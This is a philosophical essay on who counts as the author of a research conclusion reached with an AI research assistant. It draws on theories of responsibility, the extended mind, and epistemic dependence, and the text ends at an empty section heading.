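# Who is the author of a conclusion reached with AI

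## What it means to be the author of a conclusion

The author of a conclusion is usually the person who worked it out and puts it forward as true. A historian who reads the letters, decides that the accepted date of a treaty is wrong and says so in print is the author of that claim. Authorship is less clear when a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces more of it, does part of the work. An AI research assistant combines such a model with search and other tools. A person gives it a question, gets back a list of papers, a set of summaries or a finished answer with references, and may then present that answer as their own finding. Whose conclusion it is depends on what an author has to do, and "author" has several meanings.

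### The steps of epistemic work

Epistemic work is the work of reaching a conclusion. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, a study of how education researchers write about generative AI, Poudyal (2026) says this work includes defining the problem, interpreting evidence, comparing accounts, validating references and determining what to accept. In an inquiry, someone usually chooses a question, then finds evidence, screens it, weighs it, infers an answer, checks the answer and states it.

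Suppose a researcher asks whether a four-day working week raises output. The choice of question affects the answer, because a firm that closes on Fridays could raise its output per hour while its output per week falls. The researcher then searches for evidence, and a search that finds only published trials may miss firms that tried the shorter week and dropped it. Next, they screen the trials, deciding, for example, whether to keep one with no comparison group. They weigh the remaining trials against each other, perhaps a large one in which staff rated their own productivity against a small one that measured sales. They then infer an answer and check it against whatever might undermine it, such as the possibility that the firms that volunteered were unusually well run to begin with. When they state the result, they decide how strong the claim is and which workplaces it covers.

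Real inquiries return to earlier steps, and some steps matter more than others in a given case. But a different choice at any step can change the answer from yes to no, so we learn little about whose conclusion it is from hearing that an assistant "helped with the research".

### What the word "author" bundles together

Dividing the work of reaching a conclusion raises the question of which part makes someone its author. A person can have at least six relations to a conclusion. Origination means producing its content or the reasoning behind it. Warrant, which Mirończuk (2026) calls authorial warrant in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, is the ability to understand, justify and defend the conclusion. Endorsement means putting it forward as true, whoever produced it. Answerability means that others can fairly demand the reasons behind it. Accountability means facing sanction or a duty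 of repair if the conclusion proves wrong. Credit is the recognition that colleagues, employers and prize committees give for it.

Academic publishing has rules that require most of these together. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Levy (2024) explains that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to meet all four of its criteria: a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, a part in drafting or reviewing its intellectual content, approval of the final version, and agreement to be accountable for all of it. Levy argues that a great many people whom medical journals now credit as authors would fail this test, since the person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis.

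In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) split the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but different people can fill them, as in speechwriting. Someone who reads out a prepared script may be only the animator.

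On 10 December 1992 the Australian prime minister, Paul Keating, told a crowd at Redfern Park in Sydney that non-Indigenous Australians had dispossessed Indigenous people, committed murders and taken children from their mothers. No sitting prime minister had taken responsibility for this before. Don Watson wrote the speech. According to *Ghosting Politics* (Richardson, 2017), Watson later recalled that Keating read the text over breakfast and delivered it without changing a word. Keating replied in a newspaper in 2010 that Watson could not claim the "sentiments and guidance" that gave the speeches their authority.

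Keating was clearly the animator and the principal, but he and Watson disagree about who was the author. Goffman's definition doesn't settle this, because his author selects both the sentiments and the words, and here Keating claimed the sentiments while Watson had supplied the words. Keating endorsed the claims, and as prime minister he was the person anyone would have asked to defend them. He also seems to have had warrant, since Watson thought Keating understood better than he did what it would mean to say those things. The two men went on fighting about credit, which most speechwriters give up as part of the job. In an anecdote from *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, answers "Ask not" when someone asks whether he wrote the line that begins "ask not what your country can do for you".

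Blame can also fall on someone other than the speaker. Susan Blum applies Goffman's roles to Melania Trump's speech to the Republican convention, and notes that when it drew accusations of plagiarism, a staff writer took responsibility instead of Trump.

A supervised thesis divides the same relations differently. Suppose a supervisor suggests the question, points the student to the right data and is the first to see what the results mean. The student does the analysis, writes the thesis and defends it before examiners. The supervisor originated much of the conclusion, while the student endorses it, answers for it and receives the degree. Universities can accept this partly because the defence tests warrant directly. A student who can explain why the result follows, and what would count against it, has made the conclusion their own in a sense that matters for a degree, even if someone else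 thought of it first.

*Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a set of recommendations for German research on the universe and matter, states that students must take full responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of a thesis, and that AI should not generate all of its text or all of its research. The second requirement would be unnecessary if responsibility were all that mattered. Its rationale is that a thesis exists to train the student in scientific work, and students don't learn to find errors just by accepting blame for them.

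### Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility

"Taking responsibility" for a conclusion is ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson distinguishes attributing an act to someone, as something that shows what they value, from holding them to account for it, which involves making demands and responding adversely when they fail to meet them. David Shoemaker added a third sense of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed the scheme in a later book.

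An act is attributable to a person, in Shoemaker's sense, when it expresses their character (their commitments and the things they care about). Admiration and disdain are the fitting responses. Answerability concerns the quality of a person's judgment. In a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains that we can ask an answerable person why they did one thing instead of another, so they must be able to see the reasons for the alternative. Accountability concerns a person's regard for others. It makes anger or gratitude fitting, and it requires the ability to take up another person's point of view.

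Shoemaker argues that people can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A mother may go on caring for a son who is a serial killer although she judges him worthless. Her care is attributable to her because it tells us something about her, but on Shoemaker's view she isn't answerable for it, because it rests on no reasons she could offer. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be accountable for an act without being answerable for it, because we can fairly demand that they feel what they have done even if they are a poor target for criticism of their moral judgment.

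Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the threefold scheme. Smith argues that being responsible for something is just being open in principle to a demand to justify it. On this view, what Shoemaker calls accountability is the same thing in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others, and attributability is not a form of responsibility at all. Smith thinks the mother's care for her son probably does rest on reasons, such as their shared history, but admits to having no way of settling that disagreement by argument.

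The dispute matters less for research, because both sides still require reasons. Shoemaker's contrastive question is a good test of answerability. In the four-day week example, a researcher would have to explain why they concluded that the shorter week raised output, rather than that well-run firms were the ones to try it. A researcher who can only repeat the conclusion has not answered the question. Accountability needs more adjustment to fit research, where it has less to do with anger than with retractions, corrections and damaged careers. This is closer to Watson's demands and adverse responses than to Shoemaker's regard for others.

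Institutions do not always say which sense they mean. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Levy reads this as answerability, but then says that those who take responsibility also deserve the credit and bear the legal liability, which again conflates several relations. Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, instead wants each paper to have a guarantor, a human who vouches for its claims and sources and whom others can sanction if they are false. This proposal, in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, chiefly concerns accountability, which attaches to submitting a paper, however the paper was produced. Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, likewise hold that outsourcing epistemic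 work does not reduce a researcher's responsibility for mistakes. A guarantor could, in principle, be sanctioned for an error without being able to explain the reasoning that led to it.

Scholars who write about AI already separate doing the work from answering for it. Poudyal analysed 366 titles and abstracts on generative AI in higher education and found that AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions. Of the 447 verbs linked to AI by a simple proximity rule, 352 were verbs of action, and none described it as responsible for anything. These counts measure how people write abstracts, which is weak evidence of who answers for a mistake. Still, Poudyal usefully concludes from them that real responsibility requires someone who bears it, a particular claim or decision, a standard, an audience and a consequence, none of which is specified in the phrase "responsible use of AI".

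### The author of a text and the author of a conclusion

Three different writers can state the same conclusion in a journal article, a press release and a lecture. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) rejects the simplest definition of a text's author as whoever wrote it down. Copying out the Bible does not make someone its author, and one author of a scientific paper may supply the guidance and ideas while another finds the words. For Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, authorising a scientific paper as a fair representation of the evidence matters more to responsible authorship than producing the text.

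The quality of the writing is a poor guide to the quality of the argument. Koki Kato, who writes academic papers in English as a second language, reports in *An author's approval has a history* (2026) that AI sometimes improves the writing but makes the argument worse.

In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) make a well-known argument that someone can be the author of a paper they did not write. They describe a Professor Smith who gives a postdoctoral researcher the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. The postdoc drafts the paper. Smith criticises the draft, checks the revised version and signs as senior author without having written a word. Hurshman and colleagues then imagine a Professor Jones who does exactly the same with a language model, and argue that if Smith is an author, so is Jones. The parallel is strong as far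 as the text goes. But Jones arrived with the thesis, so the argument leaves open whether someone can be the author of a conclusion they did not reach.

### The four-day week in four versions

By late 2026, researchers use AI for much more than wording. In a *Nature* essay, summarised in IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Robert Braun argues that AI is now used to search, analyse, write and revise, so stating only that "AI was used" is no longer enough. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) is more specific, disclosing that ChatGPT was used to edit the language, reorganise the paper, critically examine its arguments and refine its formal formulations. Schuklenk reports that some people send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week on widely different topics. A column in the Morning Star, a British newspaper, describes physicists who credit ChatGPT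 with the key breakthrough in their paper on gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, although the server that hosts the paper does not accept a language model as an author.

The researcher studying the four-day week could use an assistant in four ways. In version 1 the assistant finds papers and the researcher does the rest. In version 2 it also screens and summarises them. In version 3 it also weighs the papers and draws the conclusion, and the researcher checks a sample. In version 4 it chooses the question too, and the researcher only approves the text.

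| Step | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher | Assistant |
| Finding papers | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Screening and summarising | Researcher | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Weighing and inferring | Researcher | Researcher | Assistant | Assistant |
| Checking | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, on a sample | Assistant, if anyone |
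| Stating the result | Researcher | Researcher | Either | Assistant; researcher approves |

In all four versions, the researcher's name goes on the paper. The researcher endorses the claim and, under present journal rules, is the one who faces the consequences if it is false. The assistant originates more of the conclusion from one version to the next. Changes in warrant are harder to read off the table because they depend on what the researcher has understood along the way.

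It is unclear at which version, if any, the author changes. The difficulty starts with version 2, where the researcher makes the inference but works from summaries. If the assistant has screened out the one trial in which output fell, the researcher has done the reasoning but the assistant has shaped the evidence. In version 3, the researcher could write every sentence of the paper without having reached its conclusion. In version 4, "approves" might mean a week of hard reading or a glance at the abstract.

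## Extended cognition and when a tool is part of the thinker

In version 3 of the four-day week study, the assistant weighs the trials and draws the conclusion, and the researcher checks a sample. Someone could still argue that the researcher reached the conclusion, because the assistant was part of how they thought. People who multiply large numbers on paper, after all, get credit for the answer. Extended cognition is the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. If it holds for AI research assistants, the researcher worked out the answer partly in their own head and partly on a company's servers.

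### Tetris, Otto and the parity principle

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) set out the thesis of extended cognition in *The extended mind*. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Picturing a shape after a quarter turn takes a player about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select a button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, and not only to place it.

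Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job from outside the skull, and its location can't be a reason to exclude it, because the dispute is about whether location matters. In general, if something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this claim the parity principle. The player and the computer form a "coupled system", in which each acts on the other and the player does worse without the computer.

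That argument covers processes, such as rotating a shape. The paper's more famous example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the role for him that memory plays for her. On their view, if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief even if nothing inside his head were different.

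Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They argue that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

"The Extended Mind" lists four features of Otto's case that bear on whether the information in his notebook counts as belief. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he reads. Fourth, he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. The paper treats this last feature as arguable, since people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, but holds that the first three certainly play a crucial role.

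### A research assistant and the four conditions

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of these conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. An AI research assistant does better, though not on every condition.

Whether an AI assistant meets the constancy condition depends on the user. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. That is frequent, but Otto opens his notebook almost every time he acts on a matter it covers. The assistant would meet the condition for a researcher who puts every question about working hours to it first, but not for one who often answers such questions from memory.

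The assistant most clearly meets the second condition, easy access, because users can ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer with little effort. Brief outages don't matter, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either, but longer ones might. According to New Scientist, Clark is concerned that people who extend their minds into generative AI are vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

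The condition of automatic endorsement is more awkward. Many users do accept an assistant's output without checking it, and Margondai and colleagues describe this as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. They point out that language models often give wrong answers confidently, so users should not endorse their output automatically. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this means that a researcher who accepts every answer without checking has a better claim to an extended mind than one who checks, and so, if extension makes a conclusion one's own, a better claim to be its author.

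This point rests on studies of overconfidence from 2024 and 2025, and a more reliable assistant would weaken it. But careful researchers differ from Otto in other ways too. Otto relies on one notebook and never seeks a second opinion, while *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) deals with researchers who give their work to several models, compare answers that may diverge and decide which to trust.

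A new conclusion fails the fourth condition. When the assistant first reports that the shorter week raises output, the researcher can't already have endorsed the claim. But if the assistant stores summaries the researcher wrote last year and returns them unchanged on request, it is much like a notebook, and it could meet all four conditions for someone who relied on it as Otto relies on his.

A defender of extension can object that these conditions are the wrong test because they concern beliefs that someone already holds, whereas authorship depends on how the researcher arrived at a new one. Tetris is then the better comparison, and the assistant easily satisfies parity, because if the researcher had compared a dozen trials in their head and inferred an answer, we would call that thinking. But parity holds equally well for a colleague who compares the trials at the next desk. So parity can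 show that the process counts as thinking, but we have to look at the link between the researcher and the assistant to tell whose thinking it is.

### Clark on generative AI

Clark applied the view to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promise. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with the knowledge in their brain, and he expects personalised AI to make this routine.

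Clark doesn't think that every such combination is healthy. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information seeking with AI, reports that he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. The paper itself distinguishes a researcher who uses AI to retrieve a reference, but keeps the judgment, from one who uses it to summarise a literature instead of reading it. A third researcher delegates more, using AI to decide what to think and which questions matter. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also start from extended cognition and warn that generative AI may leave students less cognitively active because it is likely to replace their own work.

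Hygiene does not obviously fit the case of Otto, who never scrutinises his notebook. One way to reconcile them is to relax the condition of automatic endorsement. People sometimes doubt their own memories, as when they go back to check whether they locked the door, but the memories are still theirs. Margondai and colleagues favour a looser notion, the "AI extenders" of José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which can extend a person's abilities without automatic endorsement. A careful researcher could then count as extended, but the boundary between an extension and an ordinary source becomes much harder to draw.

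### From "part of my thinking" to "my conclusion"

The argument that an assistant's conclusion belongs to its user runs as follows.

1. Whatever is part of a person's thinking is that person's own.
2. A research assistant is part of its user's thinking.
3. So the conclusion that the assistant reaches is the user's own.

The first premise sounds trivial, but it establishes less than it seems to. Someone who has a hunch in the bath originated it, and in that sense it is their own, but they may still be unable to defend it. So the argument shows at most that the researcher originated the conclusion, and their warrant for it has to come from somewhere else.

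Even if the assistant were part of the researcher's mind, that would not make the researcher the sole owner of the conclusion. Clark and Chalmers accept that other people, such as a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator, can be parts of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. But a collaborator's reasoning would still be the collaborator's, and a researcher who published it alone would be taking credit that belonged to both of them. With the assistant, too, we would still have to ask how much of the conclusion the rest of the researcher had produced.

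The second premise has attracted most of the criticism. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that a thing is part of the thinking because it interacts with a thinker in the right way, without considering what goes on inside the thing. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allow that cognition might reach beyond the brain and body, but argue that no one has made the case that it now does.

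Clark (2006), replying to them, suggests that their aim may be "merely to terminally embarrass" his side. But a defender of extension doesn't have to claim that the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and it can still be part of a system that does. The parity principle concerns whether the pencil does a job within a larger system that thinks, not whether it is merely in contact with one.

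A language model that compares trials and infers an answer does something that at least resembles reasoning, so the objection that nothing cognitive happens in the external part is weaker for a model than for a pencil. But this doesn't help the researcher's claim to authorship. Unlike a pencil, which proves nothing without a mathematician, the model might have given much the same conclusion to anyone who asked the same question. The more of the reasoning the model does, the less the researcher's part explains the result.

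Philosophers who reject extended cognition can still accept that people depend heavily on tools. Michael Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, in which thinking depends on outside props but takes place in the brain. If a person's computer files are part of their memory, they know the facts in them before looking anything up, but if they merely use the files, they know only how to find those facts. On either account, a researcher does not already know a conclusion that the assistant has yet to draw.

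#### Whether too much would count as mind

Clark and Chalmers rely on their conditions to count a notebook as part of a mind without also counting every library and website that a person has used. Consulting a guidebook once would not give Otto a standing belief, though they accept that some cases in between will have no definite answer. Strict conditions exclude the libraries and websites, but they also exclude an assistant's new conclusions. Anyone who relaxes the conditions to include the assistant has to explain why a helpful email from a colleague is still excluded.

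#### New content, opacity and the company

Unlike a notebook, which returns what people put in it, an assistant produces things that the user has never thought. Margondai and colleagues note that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative systems also take over composing thoughts. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtention" for drawing and writing with such systems, and relates it to both intention and extension. The paper raises issues including authenticity and an asymmetry of generative power.

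The novelty of an answer doesn't by itself rule out extended cognition. Long multiplication on paper also gives people answers they didn't have before, and a Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles may see a word that would not otherwise have occurred to them. But the person carries out each step of the multiplication, and the Scrabble player recognises the word. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's description of the organism as the core and "currently the most active element" of extended cognition. The researcher is clearly the most active element in version 1 of the four-day week study, but clearly not in version 4. Because he wrote "currently", Clark could say that this has changed, but a system centred on the assistant would be a poor basis for calling its conclusion the researcher's.

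Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a database can extend a language model as the notebook extends Otto. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database made from 58 of his publications, and conclude that the database does not extend the model. The model had already learned some of Clark's ideas in training, but this "redundancy problem" is not decisive, because Inga could use a notebook even for things she remembers. The agency problem is harder to dismiss. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the model plays no part in searching the database. A separate app does this and passes the results to the model.

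Their question was about the model, but the agency problem applies to people too. After a researcher asks a question, the assistant may choose every search term and every paper to open. If so, the researcher's position when the evidence arrives is more like Digital Andy's than Otto's.

A weaker objection is that the researcher can't see how the assistant came to favour one trial over another. But people can't observe how they retrieve a memory or understand a sentence either, and Clark and Chalmers point out that we count these unconscious processes as cognitive. This opacity does make a conclusion harder to defend, which is a problem for warrant whether or not the assistant is part of the mind.

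If the assistant is part of the researcher's mind, the company that runs it can alter that mind overnight, for example by replacing the model with one that gives small trials more weight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they give no categorical answer. They do note that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't stop her memories from being beliefs. That reply is less reassuring for an assistant whose model the company routinely updates.

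Defenders could accept the consequence and condemn the company. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that an institution that systematically disrupts a system people are reasoning with needs a justification in proportion to the damage, even if the system is only scaffolding, which supports thought without being part of it. This may well be right, but if so, we can object to the update without the second premise.

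### What it takes to know a conclusion

Someone who presents a conclusion as the result of an inquiry usually implies that they know it. On one prominent account, which Wheeler adopts for the sake of argument, a person knows something only if they deserve credit for believing the truth, and they earn that credit by using their cognitive abilities properly.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a case that shows why reliability may not be enough for knowledge. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device gives him thoughts about the temperature that are almost always correct, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from or checking them against a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, since he has no idea why his thought should be true. Some philosophers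 who think that a reliably formed true belief counts as knowledge would disagree.

Truetemp always has his device with him, gets its information without effort and automatically endorses it. The device therefore meets the first three of Otto's conditions, and it is also inside Truetemp's skull. If Lehrer is right, a device can be part of the machinery that produces a person's beliefs, even inside the head, without giving the person knowledge.

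Duncan Pritchard developed an account of extended knowledge in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis* (2010). According to Brad Wray, in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* (2018), creditability is central to this account and requires that the belief be attributable to the agent's cognitive ability and that the agent take responsibility for it. According to the review of *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pritchard's main requirement in a later chapter is that the device be integrated into the agent's "cognitive character", roughly the settled abilities with which someone forms beliefs.

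Truetemp seems to fail both conditions. His belief is accurate, but not because of any ability he has developed, and he can't take responsibility for a process he doesn't know about. Otto does better, because he decides what to write in the notebook and understands why he can rely on it. Truetemp could do better by learning about the device and comparing its readings with a thermometer for a month. Similarly, a researcher could screen fifty trials themselves and compare their choices with the assistant's. That would give them a reason to rely on its screening, but not yet on its inferences.

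Whether someone has the right ability also depends on what the task is for. Wheeler discusses Aizawa's example of Otis, a chemistry student who skips every class, smuggles note cards into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, Otis says the cards are part of his extended memory. The tutor replies that he did not use the capacities the exam was meant to test. Wheeler thinks Otis might have a case if he had relied on the cards for long enough to make them part of his ordinary thinking. But an examiner who wants to know what Otis can do without notes has good reason to fail him, even if the cards count as part of his mind.

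Wheeler also discusses an example from Krist Vaesen. Sissi inspects baggage at an airport with a scanner that occasionally shows fake threats to keep her alert. She spots a real gun that she would probably have missed without them. Vaesen argues that she knows the gun is there but that the credit belongs to the technology or to whoever installed it. Wheeler answers that if the scanner is truly part of Sissi's cognition, the extended Sissi, which includes the scanner, deserves the credit. If the scanner only supports her, hers may be an unusual case of knowledge without credit.

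The first half of that answer is a little too convenient, since it gives Sissi the credit by counting the tool as part of Sissi. Wheeler recognizes that such claims need a limit, and uses Calvisius Sabinus as a warning. Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory, had slaves learn poetry by heart and prompt him at dinner, and he believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that ownership earns epistemic credit but wrong about the kind of ownership, which has to be functional integration into one's own thinking rather than legal property. A subscription to a research assistant gives the user at best a legal claim like the one Sabinus had.

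### When the extension is a second knower

Sabinus's slaves also differ from Otto's notebook in that they knew the poems themselves. Wray argues that Pritchard's conditions face a problem when a person's cognition is extended by another knower rather than by an artifact such as a notebook or a telescope. His example is scientists who collaborate. He argues that the beliefs they acquire through joint research cannot meet both conditions, and there is evidence that scientists are not prepared to take responsibility for what their collaborators do.

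Suppose an economist accepts a statistician's result that she could not have produced. If the result is right, that is largely because of his ability, so her belief may not meet the first condition. We might count his ability as part of her extended cognition, but then she would have to take responsibility for how he used it, and she may reasonably refuse. An astronomer using a telescope has no such rival for the credit. She learns to point it, focus it and allow for its distortions, and can take responsibility for all of that. Pritchard rejects the objection. It leaves open whether the team as a group could know the result.

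The problem with the first condition arises whenever a belief is true because of an ability that is mostly not the believer's. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI research assistant, as an artifact, knows anything, but the problem arises either way. In version 1 of the four-day week study, the researcher reads and weighs the trials, so a correct conclusion is mainly to their credit. In version 3, the conclusion is correct mainly because the assistant weighed the trials well, even if the researcher chose a good assistant and checked a sensible sample.

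On the second condition, Wray's scientists are reluctant to take responsibility for each other's contributions, but researchers formally accept it for an assistant's, because journals require them to. Pritchard's condition presumably requires more than a signature, though. Truetemp could sign a form accepting responsibility for all his beliefs about the temperature and still not know why any of them were true. The researcher in version 3 can also read the trials that decided the result and work out whether they deserved the weight they got. The conclusion then rests partly on the researcher's own ability, whether or not the assistant was ever part of their mind.

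## Epistemic dependence and holding a conclusion on another's reasons

For most of the trials in version 3 of the four-day week study, the researcher has only the assistant's report to rely on. This kind of reliance is fairly common. The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine investigating any one of them, but not all of them.

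Epistemic dependence means having good grounds for a belief because someone or something else has the evidence for it. If people can reasonably depend on each other this way, the researcher may not need to claim that the assistant is part of their own mind. They could hold the conclusion while admitting that the reasons for it are the assistant's.

### Hardwig on deferring to experts

Hardwig imagines an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none but has good reasons to believe the expert does. He argues that the layperson then has a good reason to believe the claim, though an odd one, because it isn't evidence that the claim is true. For example, the case against smoking gets no stronger when one more person hears that cancer researchers have made it. If each person in a chain trusts the next, the chain has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself.

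A layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, or to judge or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, expects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, but he still thinks his belief in it is rational. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

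Hardwig also makes the stronger claim that laypeople usually ought to defer to experts, because those who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. It is sensible to ask other experts about the first expert, but the layperson then has to trust them too.

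He allows two exceptions. First, a layperson can refuse to defer if they find that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. Second, if the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit to choosing a side without good grounds.

### A paper with 99 authors

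Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved charm. A few people drafted the paper, and the team met to argue about the analysis. Hardwig says that many people who co-author a paper like this do not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

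Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern. Suppose Ann knows that *m* is true and Ben knows that *n* is true. Cara knows that Ann knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*. Dev knows that Ben knows *n*, that Cara knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. Dev concludes that *p* is true, but nobody has all the reasons for it.

Hardwig rejects the answer that nobody knows *p*, because then much of modern science wouldn't be knowledge. That leaves two other answers.

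The first is that Dev knows *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence. This fits how scientists behave, since they cite such results and build on them as knowledge. The drawback is that people could then know things they don't understand. Hardwig imagines a physicist with unsurpassed credentials telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the credentials but has no idea what a quark is, so it sounds strange to say that he now knows something about quarks.

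The second answer is that only the group knows *p*, so Dev is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thinks this may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it. But it requires a group that can know and believe things its members don't. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* describes this as a large commitment with little clear benefit. It also objects to the proposal that such knowledge has no knower, because this separates knowledge from the people who are supposed to have it. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, adds that when we say a team knows something, we can often just mean that its members know it with each other's help. Anyone who means more has to show why this reading fails.

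I see no need to choose the group here. The first answer assumes less, and its main drawback concerns understanding, which we can ask for separately.

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig considered what this dependence rests on. A physicist who uses a colleague's data relies on the colleague's character as well as her skill. The colleague has to be truthful and careful, and she must not overestimate how much she knows. Hardwig concluded that trust can be more basic than evidence, because scientists can get much of their evidence only by trusting others.

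### Who earns the credit for a true belief

*Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (Greco 2004) defends the view that a knower must deserve credit for being right. Wheeler adopted this view for the sake of argument. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposed a counterexample to it. In it, Morris arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes her, and she is right.

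Lackey thinks that Morris knows where the tower is but that the stranger deserves the credit. Morris did use some judgment, since he wouldn't have asked a toddler or believed someone who said the tower was in France. But that judgment doesn't explain why he got the right directions, because he could just as easily have picked a confident adult who was wrong.

Greco's side has several replies. Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, distinguishes praising someone for a true belief from attributing it to them, so the belief might be attributable to Morris even though he did nothing praiseworthy. *Responsibility for Testimonial Belief* argues that knowledge from testimony comes from an essentially social ability. For Pritchard, the believer's own ability must be a significant part of the explanation, but it needn't be the main one.

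Lackey doubts that partial credit for reaching a true conclusion is enough for knowledge. In one example, Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day her roommate removes a negation sign as a joke, and after the second she adds one somewhere else. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves some of the credit because she did most of the work, but too much luck was involved for her to know that the conclusion is true. If partial credit doesn't give Isabella knowledge, it can't be what gives Morris knowledge either.

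If Lackey is right, a person can know something without earning credit for being right about it. This result is useful for thinking about authorship. Morris can tell his family where the tower is, but he would be lying if he said he had worked it out.

She does allow that someone who researches a doctor's background before a consultation may deserve some credit for the belief that results. A researcher could similarly compare several assistants on trials the researcher had already read. They would then deserve much more credit than Morris, but for choosing a good source, since the assistant would still have weighed the other trials.

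### When no one can vouch for the whole

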